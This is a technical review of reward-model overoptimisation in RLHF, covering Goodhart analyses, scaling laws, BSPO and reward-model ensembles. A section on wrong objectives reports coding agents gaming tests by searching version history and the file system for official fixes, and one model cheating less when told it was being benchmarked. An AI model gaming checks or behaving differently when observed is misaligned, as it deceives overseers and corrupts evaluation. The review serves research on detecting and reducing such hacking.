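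In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out when such selection improves true utility. (Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They split the proxy reward into true utility and error, and call the error heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value shrinks more slowly than any exponential as that value grows. If the error is heavy-tailed, independent of utility and sufficiently more extreme than utility, then raising the proxy reward threshold eventually returns average utility to its level in the base model. If utility and error are light-tailed and independent, and utility has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises utility without limit.

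A KL penalty does not rule out policies that raise the proxy reward by exploiting its errors. If the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, a policy can raise the share of responses with errors above 100 from one in a million to one in a hundred. This adds about 1.5 to the average proxy reward at a KL divergence of 0.08. Making errors above 10,000 more common can add the same amount at a divergence of 0.002. With a standard normal error, the same gain requires a divergence of at least 1.125. Kwa and colleagues point out that other kinds of policy also score well, so training may not find the ones that exploit errors.

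They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model were roughly normal. A search for token sequences with very high scores found only sequences with modest scores, which the chat model was extremely unlikely to produce. Both results suggest light tails, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible text.

Even when errors are light-tailed, stronger selection may stop improving quality if the error depends on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is standard normal and the error averages zero at every level of quality. Errors have variance 4 for responses with quality between −1 and 1, and all other responses have no error. Scores above 4 come almost entirely from the responses with errors, so the quality of the top-scoring response levels off at about 1 as selection gets stronger. (The paper puts the limit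 at 0, but among the responses with errors, those of higher quality need a smaller error to reach the same score.) Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why gold reward falls in practice.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) similarly distinguishes harmless from harmful error. In that paper, normally distributed errors weaken the link between a measure and its goal, while errors with thicker power-law tails than the goal's can reverse the link among the highest scores.

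### How gold reward fell in experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the standard measurements of overoptimisation. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard because human labels would have cost too much. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels. They then optimised policies against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling or PPO.

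Gold reward rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these curves fitted the results:

- For best-of-n, gold reward = d(α − βd).
- For reinforcement learning, gold reward = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results with up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

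Gao and colleagues attributed part of the gap between proxy and gold reward to noise, which lowers α. They expected the fall in gold reward, represented by β, to come mainly from extrapolation. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Larger proxies had a smaller β. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Adding a KL penalty to PPO worked no better than stopping training early, although they warned that this result might depend on their settings.

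Later work extended the law in two directions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. They modelled responses as independent normal draws and proved that

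gain in gold reward ≤ σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where σ is the spread of gold reward, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Choosing the best of 100 has a KL divergence of about 3.6, so with plenty of data the limit is 2.69σ, slightly more than the 2.51 that a perfect reward model achieved in the example above.

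Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 pairs, and their proxy reward models had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The highest gold reward that best-of-n reached closely followed √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Raising M from 600 to 300,000 increases √(log M) by only 40%. They conclude that optimising a reward model closely resembles using noisy comparisons to pick the best of many normally distributed draws. This supports the view that selection among uncertain estimates is a large part of reward-model optimisation, although they have not yet tested the √(log M) relationship with human preferences or policy training.

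### Four causes

A policy's proxy reward can rise for at least four reasons even when the policy hasn't improved, and a second critic or reward model can detect only some of them.

| Cause | What happens | Can a second model detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Selection on noise | The chosen response has a lucky error in its score | Yes, if the two models' errors are independent |
| Extrapolation | The response is unlike anything in the reward model's data | Only if the two models extrapolate differently |
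| Shared bias | The preference data favour something undesirable | No, because both models learn it |
| Wrong objective | The reward is exact but does not measure what the designers want | No, because neither model is mistaken |

In the best-of-100 example, the first reward model gives the winner an average score of 3.55. A second reward model with independent errors would give it an average of 1.77, and the difference would reveal the overestimate. As with two critics, this works less well if the errors are correlated. At a correlation of 0.8, the second model's score would average 3.19, which would hide most of the overestimate.

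Models of the same type often make the same extrapolation errors, because they tend to continue a trend in the same way. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a simple example in which a straight line is used to choose a treatment dose. The line fits the available data accurately, but the dose with the best prediction lies at the end of the range, where data are sparse. The line predicts a large benefit there, but the real benefit is zero. Fitting a second line on separate data to evaluate the chosen dose does not help, because both lines make the same error. The separation of choosing from scoring in double Q-learning fails in the same way.

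Shared bias comes from the people or models that label the data. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. The people watching had approved of the appearance, so any reward model that learned their judgements well would have rewarded it too. Detecting the error would take different evidence, such as a view from another angle. Synthetic experiments with a gold reward model exclude this cause because they treat the gold model's labels as correct by definition.

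### An exact reward for the wrong thing

The clearest cases of a wrong objective come from coding agents rewarded for passing tests. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave frontier models hard, previously unseen programming problems in an environment with the answers removed. Nearly every model tried to find the answer instead of working it out. Some searched the project's history for the official fix, then the version-control system's underlying storage, and finally the rest of the file system. These attempts were most common on the hardest problems. Gui argues that the models learned to do this during reinforcement learning in environments where such searches worked.

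Suppose an agent in one of those training environments finds the official fix and copies it. The tests pass and the reward is 1. A critic given the transcript up to that point should correctly predict a value close to 1, and adding more critics would not change the prediction. Training without a critic, as in GRPO, would reinforce the behaviour just as well. The problem is that the reward does not depend on how the agent obtained the fix.

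*Countdown-Code* (2026) measures this gap directly, using a number puzzle in which a program can check both whether a solution passes its tests and whether its mathematics is correct. Large models first trained on examples of which about 1% contained cheating cheated nearly 100% of the time within a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, but base models that had not trained on those examples did not. Training can only reinforce a hack after the policy has come across it, so the policy's existing tendencies matter as well as the reward.

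Cheating is still common in some current models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports on tests by the safety firm Gray Swan in which the share of scenarios with reward hacking ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Low rates in tests may not carry over to ordinary use. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a tentative study from November, found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in one environment, but in only 7% when told in the prompt that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

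*The Verification Horizon* (2026) separates undeserved passes in which the agent exploits a shortcut from ordinary false positives, in which the agent works honestly but the tests are incomplete. In the second case, the test result is an estimate of correctness that is sometimes too high. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 solutions from the training data of one coding model and found that 19.4% passed their tests but behaved differently from the correct fix in a situation the task described. A second, independently written set of tests could catch many of these errors, but a second critic trained on the original test results could not.

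There is also direct evidence that upward errors in a grader are harmful. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used tasks in which 4-billion-parameter models explain the decisions of rules written as programs, which makes the true reward of every response exactly known. The researchers trained some models on this exact reward and others on deliberately flawed versions of it. Training with one overly generous verifier lowered the true reward in every repeated run, and a second generous verifier, built differently, did more damage.

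### BSPO: changing only the value function

If extrapolation by the reward model causes reward hacking, a developer could leave the reward model's scores unchanged and make the critic pessimistic about unfamiliar text. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, using a method called behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO).

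It begins with a model of the text on which the reward model trained. Let π_D(a|s) be the probability that token a comes next after text s in that data. A token is supported if this probability is above zero. BSPO then changes the critic's target:

- If a is supported, the target for Q(s, a) is the usual r + γ E[Q(s′, a′)].
- If a is unsupported, the target is Q_min, the lowest value that any action could have.

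Dai and colleagues proved that repeated updates toward these targets converge. An unsupported token ends up with the value Q_min. A supported token keeps its ordinary value unless the policy might write an unsupported token later, which can lower it. They also proved that, with exact values, each policy update improves the policy until it is the best one that uses only supported tokens. CQL and ensemble penalties lack this property because they can also lower the values of familiar actions.

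Dai and colleagues keep the reward model's original language-model output alongside its new scoring output and train both on the preference data, so one network supplies both the reward and π_D with almost no overhead. Because the network gives every token some probability, they treat a token as unsupported if its probability is below 0.0001. PPO's critic estimates V instead of Q, so they set its target to −15 for the state after an unsupported token.

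This penalty affects the policy only through PPO's use of the critic's later predictions. By the earlier formula for advantage errors, lowering the next state's value by 15 lowers the advantage of the token that led there by 15(1 − λ), which is 0.75 at the common setting of λ = 0.95 and zero at λ = 1. Following the advice to raise λ to protect the policy from critic errors would therefore also weaken or remove BSPO's correction.

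#### The experiments

Dai and colleagues used the same kind of synthetic set-up as Gao and colleagues. They trained an 8-billion-parameter gold model on 57,000 preference pairs and used it to relabel 30,000 pairs for the proxies, which had 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. The policy was Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model.

They first checked whether support predicts the proxy's accuracy. They collected responses from ordinary PPO training, paired each with the initial model's response to the same prompt, and checked whether the proxy and the gold model preferred the same one. The two agreed on 75.91% of pairs when the PPO responses contained only supported tokens, and on 58.10% when they contained unsupported ones. Guessing would give 50%. Two further runs gave 71.56% against 62.25%, and 74.81% against 59.01%. Unsupported responses also became more common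 as training went on.

The main experiment compared BSPO with five alternatives: PPO without a KL penalty, PPO with one, a method that tries to hold the proxy reward below the level where gold reward starts to fall, and two methods based on four reward models. Proxy reward rose under all of them. Gold reward eventually fell under most of the alternatives, but under BSPO it kept rising for all three proxy sizes and reached the highest level. The number of unsupported tokens per response rose sharply in the runs that overoptimized and stayed low under BSPO. Gold reward under BSPO was still rising at KL divergences where gold reward under PPO with a KL penalty had begun to fall, so distance from the initial policy was a poor guide to where the proxy failed.

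The results held when the researchers mislabelled 15% of the proxy's training data and when they used a different dataset. In another test, without a gold model, they trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on the original preference data and had GPT-4o compare the resulting policies. The table gives each policy's win rate against the initial model.

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
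|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Lowest of several reward models | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

The percentages are consistent with a test of 252 prompts, which would give each a standard error of about 3 points. BSPO's gain after 158 steps is therefore clear, but PPO's decline could be due to chance.

#### What BSPO proves

These results are good evidence that a reward model's errors on unfamiliar text contribute to overoptimization. BSPO used the same reward model as PPO and treated familiar text in the same way, yet it avoided the fall in gold reward. The results are weaker evidence that the errors were overestimates, because accuracy on pairs does not show whether scores were too high or too low. Late in training, the reward model presumably scores the new response higher in nearly every pair, and if so, most of its mistakes are overestimates. But those responses have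 also been optimized the most against the reward model. Some of the drop in accuracy could therefore come from selection on noise, which would affect familiar responses just as much if they had been through as much training.

The gold model is also a limitation. It is a language model trained on preference data, and it scores responses more consistently than people do. Any bias it shares with the proxy counts as good quality, so the main experiment cannot show whether BSPO reduces hacking of a shared bias. The test with GPT-4o is closer to real use, but GPT-4o is also a model with its own biases.

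The result also depends on the threshold for support. Dai and colleagues found that values from 0.000001 to 0.0001 worked, while 0.001 and 0.0000001 slowed improvement. The higher threshold probably rules out some good tokens, and the lower one lets through unfamiliar ones. The exact penalty mattered less, since values from −10 to −25 gave similar curves. A token-by-token test can also miss unfamiliar responses made entirely of likely tokens, such as a sensible sentence repeated fifty times.

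BSPO also constrains behaviour. It lowers the critic's value for an unsupported token even when the text that follows would score well, which makes the critic less accurate at predicting proxy reward. The penalty steers the policy back toward text that resembles the preference data, much as BCQ keeps a robot close to recorded actions. A simpler method would block every token below the threshold during generation, and in theory it would have the same best policy. The paper does not compare BSPO with this method, so the gain may come entirely from staying within the data rather than from correcting values.

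BSPO's critic also learns where the reward model had training data, which is information a second critic would lack. AsyPPO's two critics learned from the same rewards, so taking the lower of their estimates could not have revealed an error in those rewards.

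## Do ensemble minimums of reward models reduce reward hacking?

Training against several reward models usually produces less reward hacking than training against one. Using the lowest of their scores instead of the average helped in some experiments and slightly hurt in others. Neither method protects against errors that all the models share, and models trained on the same preference data share many errors.

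### Three ways to combine scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning the scores of several reward models into a single reward:

- The mean rule uses the average score.
- The worst-case rule uses the lowest score, as SAC-N does with its critics.
- The uncertainty-weighted rule uses the average minus λ times the variance of the scores.

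The table applies these rules to three invented responses, with four reward models and λ = 0.5.

| Response | Four scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Poor answer that one model overrates | 11, 1, 1, 1 | 3.5 | 1 | −5.9 |
| Poor answer that all four overrate | 11, 11, 11, 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

The mean rule prefers the second response to the first, although three of the four models score it lower. The two pessimistic rules avoid this mistake. All three rules choose the third response, because its four scores are equal and so give no sign of an error.

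Taking the minimum also requires the reward models' scores to share a common zero point. Because Bradley-Terry training fixes only the differences between scores, one model might score everything 5 points lower than the others. That model would then nearly always supply the minimum, and the ensemble would behave like a single model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevented this by adding a small training term that pulls the two scores in each preference pair toward a sum of zero.

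### What a shared error leaves behind

Suppose each model's score is the true quality of the response plus an error with variance 1. Part of the error is common to all the models, with variance ρ, and the rest is private to each model, with variance 1 − ρ:

error of model i = √ρ · c + √(1 − ρ) · uᵢ

Here c and each uᵢ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and ρ is also the correlation between any two models' errors. The lowest of four such draws averages −1.03. Taking the minimum of four models therefore lowers the score by 1.03√(1 − ρ) on average, or 0.33 at ρ = 0.9, but leaves the shared error unchanged.

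In this example, that reduction of 0.33 is the same on average for every response, so it does not affect which one is chosen. The mean and the minimum then differ only in how noisy they are. Averaging four models reduces the variance of the private errors to 0.25(1 − ρ), while taking the minimum reduces it only to 0.49(1 − ρ). The next table applies this to the earlier example of choosing the best of 100 responses.

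| ρ | Average reduction from the minimum | Quality chosen by one model | By the mean of four | By the minimum of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.03 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Using four reward models instead of one hardly improves the choice of response when their errors are highly correlated. The ensemble helps when the errors are less correlated, but taking the mean score then works better than taking the minimum. The minimum can beat the mean when the models' scores differ much more for some responses than for others, as they do for the second response in the first table.

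### Fine-tuning seeds and noisy labels

Coste and colleagues used the same kind of synthetic set-up as Gao, Schulman and Hilton's scaling-law experiments. A gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and the researchers trained five proxy reward models on the labels. All five started from the same pretrained model and used the same data, differing only in the random seed, which changed the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the examples. In some experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human labellers. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and in the main experiments each proxy had 44 million.

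Best-of-n chose from up to 12,500 responses per prompt. All three rules (mean, worst case and uncertainty-weighted) achieved a higher final gold reward than a single proxy, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, gold reward eventually fell under the mean rule but not under the two pessimistic rules, though their lead over the mean was small. In that setting, the mean rule's chosen responses beat a single proxy's on 57.8% of prompts, compared with 58.3% for the worst case and 58.2% for the uncertainty-weighted rule.

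The choice of rule mattered more in PPO training. With the smallest proxies (7 million parameters), policies trained on the mean beat those trained on a single proxy only 50.8% of the time. Policies trained with the worst-case rule won 57.9% of the time and those trained with the uncertainty-weighted rule won 59.0%, each with a standard deviation of nearly 4 points across the five single proxies.

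The two pessimistic rules stopped overoptimization in PPO only when Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough and barely reduced performance. A single proxy reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered the final gold reward considerably.

The researchers also tracked how much the five proxies disagreed during PPO training with noisy labels. The variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold under the mean rule and about 20% under the uncertainty-weighted rule. A policy trained on the mean evidently moved toward responses that some proxies scored much higher than others did, which is when pessimism should help.

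A developer could not have avoided overoptimization by using validation loss to pick a single proxy. The proxy with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize in best-of-n, while some with lower losses did.

### Pretraining seeds and human preferences

Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether reward models' errors are more independent when the models differ from the start of pretraining. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each copy five times for each of three tasks, giving 25 reward models per size and task. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, continuing a helpful dialogue, and writing summaries consistent with their source. The first two used human preferences.

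The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but their scores differed much more on responses that one of them had selected. When a 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, the average score it gave rose from 0.67 to 2.88. Models with the same pretraining gave the selected summaries an average of 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. The selecting model therefore overrated its choices by 0.53 relative to models with different pretraining. Comparing it only with models that shared its pretraining would have exposed less than half of that overestimate.

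The next table gives the share of prompts on which best-of-n with 3-billion-parameter reward models beat the starting policy. A larger T5 reward model judged the comparisons. Each ensemble had five members.

| Reward models | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Dialogue, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Different fine-tuning seeds, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Different fine-tuning seeds, minimum | 86.8% | 78.8% |
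| Different pretraining seeds, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Different pretraining seeds, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Every ensemble beat the single model, and different pretraining seeds helped more than different fine-tuning seeds. The minimum did worse than the mean in all four comparisons, but it was slightly ahead with the smallest reward models on Reddit summaries, at 72.7% against 72.1% for ensembles with different pretraining seeds. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that high variance among the models may be a bigger problem in that case.

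The reinforcement learning experiments used the mean minus one standard deviation instead of the minimum. Gold reward still fell when the reward models were small and the KL penalty was weak. The table shows this for dialogue with 220-million-parameter reward models, using the larger model's scores.

| Reward models | KL weight 0.05 | KL weight 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Different fine-tuning seeds, mean | 1.50 | 0.04 |
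| Different fine-tuning seeds, mean minus deviation | 1.59 | 0.24 |
| Different pretraining seeds, mean | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Different pretraining seeds, mean minus deviation | 1.70 | 0.64 |

Ensembling reward models with different pretraining seeds protected the policy from reward hacking far more than subtracting the standard deviation did. In that ensemble, the subtraction made the fall worse.

#### Hacks that every member rewarded

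Eisenstein and colleagues then read the trained policies' outputs and found habits that the ensembles had not prevented. In dialogue, about half of the responses became lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and the passages they copied from the posts became about twice as long. Policies trained for factual consistency learned to write short summaries with few numbers, which left fewer opportunities for error.

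These measurements used the mean of an ensemble with different pretraining seeds, so they do not directly test the minimum. When each member was used alone, the Reddit summaries still grew longer and the factual summaries still lost numbers. If every member's score rises, the minimum rises too. The effect on lists is less clear, because only three of the five members led to them at the same high rate when used alone. The minimum might have slowed the increase in lists if the other two members rewarded them little.

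The researchers' explanation is that ensembles detect uncertainty well where the training data make a comparison close, but underestimate uncertainty far from the data, where all the members extrapolate the same trend. This may also be why BSPO's penalty on unfamiliar text outperformed an ensemble minimum.

### Why the two studies reached different verdicts

Both studies found that ensembles beat single reward models. Coste and colleagues reported that the pessimistic rules practically eliminated overoptimization, while Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. Several differences in study design help explain why their conclusions differ.

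With synthetic labels, the proxies had fewer shared errors, because the gold model's own biases count as quality. The label noise also came from random flips, which have no pattern for all five proxies to learn, whereas human labellers may consistently favour longer or more confident answers. Random noise mostly produces errors that differ between proxies, which an ensemble is good at removing.

The amount of reward hacking detected depended on the judge too. Eisenstein and colleagues also had PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen the preference data, evaluate the policies. It detected more reward hacking than the larger T5 reward model, which was trained on the same data as the ensemble. A judge trained on the same preferences is likely to share some of the ensemble's errors.

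The studies also measured different points in training. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy roughly to convergence for each KL weight. Coste and colleagues tracked gold reward within each run. Most of their runs lasted 3,000 steps, but they extended one experiment to 10,000 and found it stable.

The disagreement over whether the minimum helps fits the calculation above. The minimum helps when the proxy reward models are small and trained on noisy labels, because their scores for some responses differ widely. The scores of larger models with cleaner training differ less, so the extra noise from taking the minimum outweighs the benefit of being conservative.

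### One formula for all three rules

Coste's three rules looked like separate inventions until Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived them from one formula. They replace the single score with a probability distribution p over the possible rewards of a response. The derivation then imagines an opponent who wants the expected reward to be low:

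1. The opponent may replace p with any other distribution Q, but pays a cost of β times the KL divergence of Q from p.
2. The opponent's best choice is to multiply the probability of each reward r by exp(−r/β), which shifts weight toward low rewards.
3. The expected reward under that choice, plus the opponent's cost, is the pessimistic reward: −β log E[exp(−r/β)], where the average is over p.

When β is very large, the penalty keeps the opponent from changing p, and the formula gives the mean. When β approaches 0, the opponent puts all the weight on the lowest reward, which gives the worst-case rule. If p is a normal distribution, the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 1/(2β).

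For the scores 11, 1, 1 and 1, the exact formula gives 3.41 at β = 100, 2.72 at β = 10 and 1.29 at β = 1. The uncertainty-weighted rule gives −5.9 at β = 1, because it assumes a normal distribution and these four scores are far from one. Hahami and colleagues point out that a value below every member's score is too pessimistic for any opponent in their derivation to justify.

They propose setting β to the weight of the KL penalty, so λ would not have to be chosen separately. With a KL weight of 0.01, as in Coste's PPO experiments, λ would be 50, whereas 0.5 worked well in those experiments. The exact formula at that β would be nearly identical to the minimum. Hahami and colleagues allow the two weights to differ and suggest that a freely chosen λ may compensate for badly calibrated uncertainty.

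The derivation's case for pessimism depends on assuming an opponent. A second derivation in the same paper averages over the unknown reward in the ordinary Bayesian way and gets +β log E[exp(r/β)], which raises the reward of uncertain responses instead of lowering it. Assuming an opponent is reasonable when optimization pushes the policy toward errors in the reward, but the paper includes no experiments to test the assumption. The variance is also hard to estimate from a few models. With five, its relative error is about 71%.

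### How far more members can help

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) gives a convergence theorem for large ensembles. The theorem applies to the mean rule and to policies that fully optimise reward minus a KL penalty.

1. The optimal policy multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales, where β is now the KL weight. An error of 0.5 in the reward therefore multiplies a response's relative probability by about 150 at β = 0.1.
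2. If two reward functions are close on the starting policy's responses, the policies trained on them earn similar gold reward. The gap is at most a constant times the typical difference between the two rewards.
3. The average of n independently drawn reward models approaches their expected score at a rate of 1/√n, so the policy's gold reward converges at that rate as well.

If the reward models are right on average, the policy approaches the one that the gold reward would have produced. But if they share a bias, adding more members brings the policy closer to the best one for the biased reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues present this as an explanation of the shared hacks that Eisenstein and colleagues observed.

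The rate is more informative than the bound. In the worst case, the constant is exp(2M/β)/β, where M is the largest absolute reward. For M = 1 and β = 0.1, this is about 5 billion, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for an ensemble of five. The paper reports no experiments with ensembles.

A similar result would not hold for the minimum in general, because its penalty grows with the number of members, as in the formula for SAC-N. Adding members would therefore keep lowering the rewards of responses on which they disagree, even if all of them were right on average.

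#### Effective members

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, by Afrin and Shihab (2026), adds a limited search to the analysis, as in best-of-n. If J models have errors of equal variance and average correlation ρ, their mean is as accurate as the mean of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent models. Four models with ρ = 0.9 are worth 1.08. When Afrin and Shihab measured real panels of four, they were worth about 1.5, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, the minimum of four would lower a score by 0.69 standard deviations of a single model's error.

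That estimate may be too pessimistic. True quality was unknown, so errors were measured against another model's scores. Any noise in those scores appears in every estimated error, which makes the panel's errors seem more correlated than they are.

If the error of the ensemble mean has variance v and a light-tailed distribution, the highest-scoring of K responses is overrated by at most √(2v log K) on average, apart from any constant offset for the prompt. For K = 100 and ρ = 0.9, this bound is 3.03 for one model, 2.92 for four and 2.88 for an infinite number.

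Disagreement among the reward models cannot reveal the error they share. Suppose some feature adds 2 to every model's score. The scores would be the same if the feature really made responses better by 2, so no formula that uses only the scores can distinguish the two cases. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general and conclude that detecting a shared error requires outside evidence or further assumptions.

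In a test on GSM8K mathematics problems, five reward models chose among 32 solutions per problem from a very small language model. At least one solution was correct for 44 of the 120 test problems. Ranking solutions by the minimum of the five scores chose a correct one for 13 problems, compared with 12 for the mean and 9 for the best single model. The uncertainty-weighted rule matched the minimum. The one-problem difference between the minimum and the mean is not evidence that either is better. The ensemble had a small but detectable benefit, raising the success rate by 2.8 percentage points over the average single model, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8.

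### Evaluators from different model families

If shared pretraining causes shared errors, combining models from different developers should help. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tried this with general language models as evaluators. An evaluator is given a problem, a solution and the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to "Yes", so training needs no answer key.

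With Qwen3-4B as both policy and evaluator, accuracy on GSM8K rose from about 30% to more than 90%, close to the accuracy reached by training with the true answers. When training continued much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to repeat its final answer and to add empty assurances that no other conclusion was possible.

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the policy itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy collapsed again late in training. Most of the evaluators approved solutions with the same kind of empty reasoning.

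This experiment averaged the evaluators' log-probabilities instead of taking the minimum, but such an average already penalises disagreement. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, averaging the logarithms is equivalent to a probability of 0.31, whereas the ordinary average is 0.75. A minimum would be stricter still, at 0.01. Most but perhaps not all of the evaluators endorsed the bad solutions, so a minimum might have delayed the collapse.

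Showing the evaluator the correct answers to a small share of the training problems worked better than adding three more evaluators. Accuracy stayed stable when the share was 10% and declined slightly when it was 1%.

### An ensemble minimum without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but the policy still implies a reward. This reward equals β log(π/π_ref) up to a constant for each prompt, where π is the probability that the trained policy gives a response and π_ref is the reference model's probability. Taking the minimum of several implied rewards therefore means taking the minimum of several probabilities.

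Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, built a method called PEPO on this idea. It works in four steps:

1. Divide the preference data into L separate parts.
2. Train one policy on each part with a slightly cautious version of DPO. Each policy is a small set of added weights on the same language model.
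3. Give each possible response the lowest probability that any of the L policies assigns to it, after a correction for each prompt.
4. Rescale these values so that they add up to 1, and sample a response.

For example, suppose one policy gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If we ignore the correction, the minimums are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, which rescale to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The ensemble favours B because it is the only response that has a low probability under neither policy.

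Summing the minima over all possible texts is infeasible, so PEPO can instead draw a response from one policy and accept it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any policy gives that response, divided by the probability the sampled policy gives it. In the example, this accepts half of the proposed responses. For the larger experiments, Barla and colleagues used a faster approximation that takes the minimum token by token.

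In the PEPO experiments, ordinary DPO improved for a few passes through the data and then got much worse, while PEPO with enough ensemble members improved and then levelled off. At each method's best point, an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy trained with PEPO beat its starting model 76.1% of the time, compared with 70.7% and 69.7% for two other pessimistic forms of DPO. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral policy, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%.

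An ensemble of three members was enough for Llama, and two were enough for the 7-billion-parameter models. Adding more made two of the three models worse because each member then learned from less data. This matches the paper's theoretical recommendation to use the smallest ensemble that is reliably pessimistic. The paper also proves that the method can compete with any policy whose responses the data cover well, but the proof applies only to a finite set of prompts and responses that the learner can store in a table.

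PEPO's members are more independent than Coste's proxies because they train on separate parts of the data, so accidental labelling errors in one part do not affect members trained on the others. They are not fully independent, because a preference that labellers show throughout the data will appear in every part, and all members start from the same language model. The main comparisons do not include an average of the same members, so we cannot tell from them how much of the gain came from taking the minimum.

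### Cheaper ensembles

Five separate reward models take about five times the memory and computation of one. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) reduced both in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* by giving one language model three output heads and using the lowest of their scores. The heads differ only in their last layer, as the two Q heads in ILQL do.

In PPO training with a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, the three heads produced about the same gold reward as three complete models, and both avoided the overoptimization that ordinary PPO showed. This may be because three heads provide enough variety, or because three complete models that differ only in fine-tuning have little more variety than three heads. Eisenstein's results support the second explanation. Ahmed and colleagues also acknowledge an earlier finding that disagreement among heads on a shared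 network is only weakly related to actual error.

Other methods merge several models into one. WARM averages the weights of separately fine-tuned reward models. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) instead merges parts of a single model. It copies some of the model's layers into eight experts, trains these on preference data, and then merges them back into ordinary layers. One expert processes every token and keeps 75% of the weight in the merged model.

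With a 1.1-billion-parameter base model, PPO generally reached higher gold reward with the best versions of UMM-RM than with WARM or with four-model ensembles under any of Coste's three rules. Gold reward still declined after its peak. The gold model was trained on the same preference data as the proxies, so the comparison could miss errors they shared.

A merged model takes no more compute to run than a single reward model, but it produces only one score, so there is no disagreement to measure or minimum to take. Merging can therefore reduce errors specific to individual models, as averaging does, but it cannot make the reward more cautious where the original models differed.

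Cost may limit how often developers use full ensembles. Monteiro Paes and colleagues call reward ensembling widely used, but their examples are research experiments, and they do not name a production model trained this way.

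## Can a single reward model be made pessimistic?

A developer who lacks the resources for an ensemble can make a single reward model pessimistic by lowering its scores for responses it probably scores inaccurately. The methods differ in how they identify those responses. All of them can also penalize good responses that are merely unusual, some more than others.

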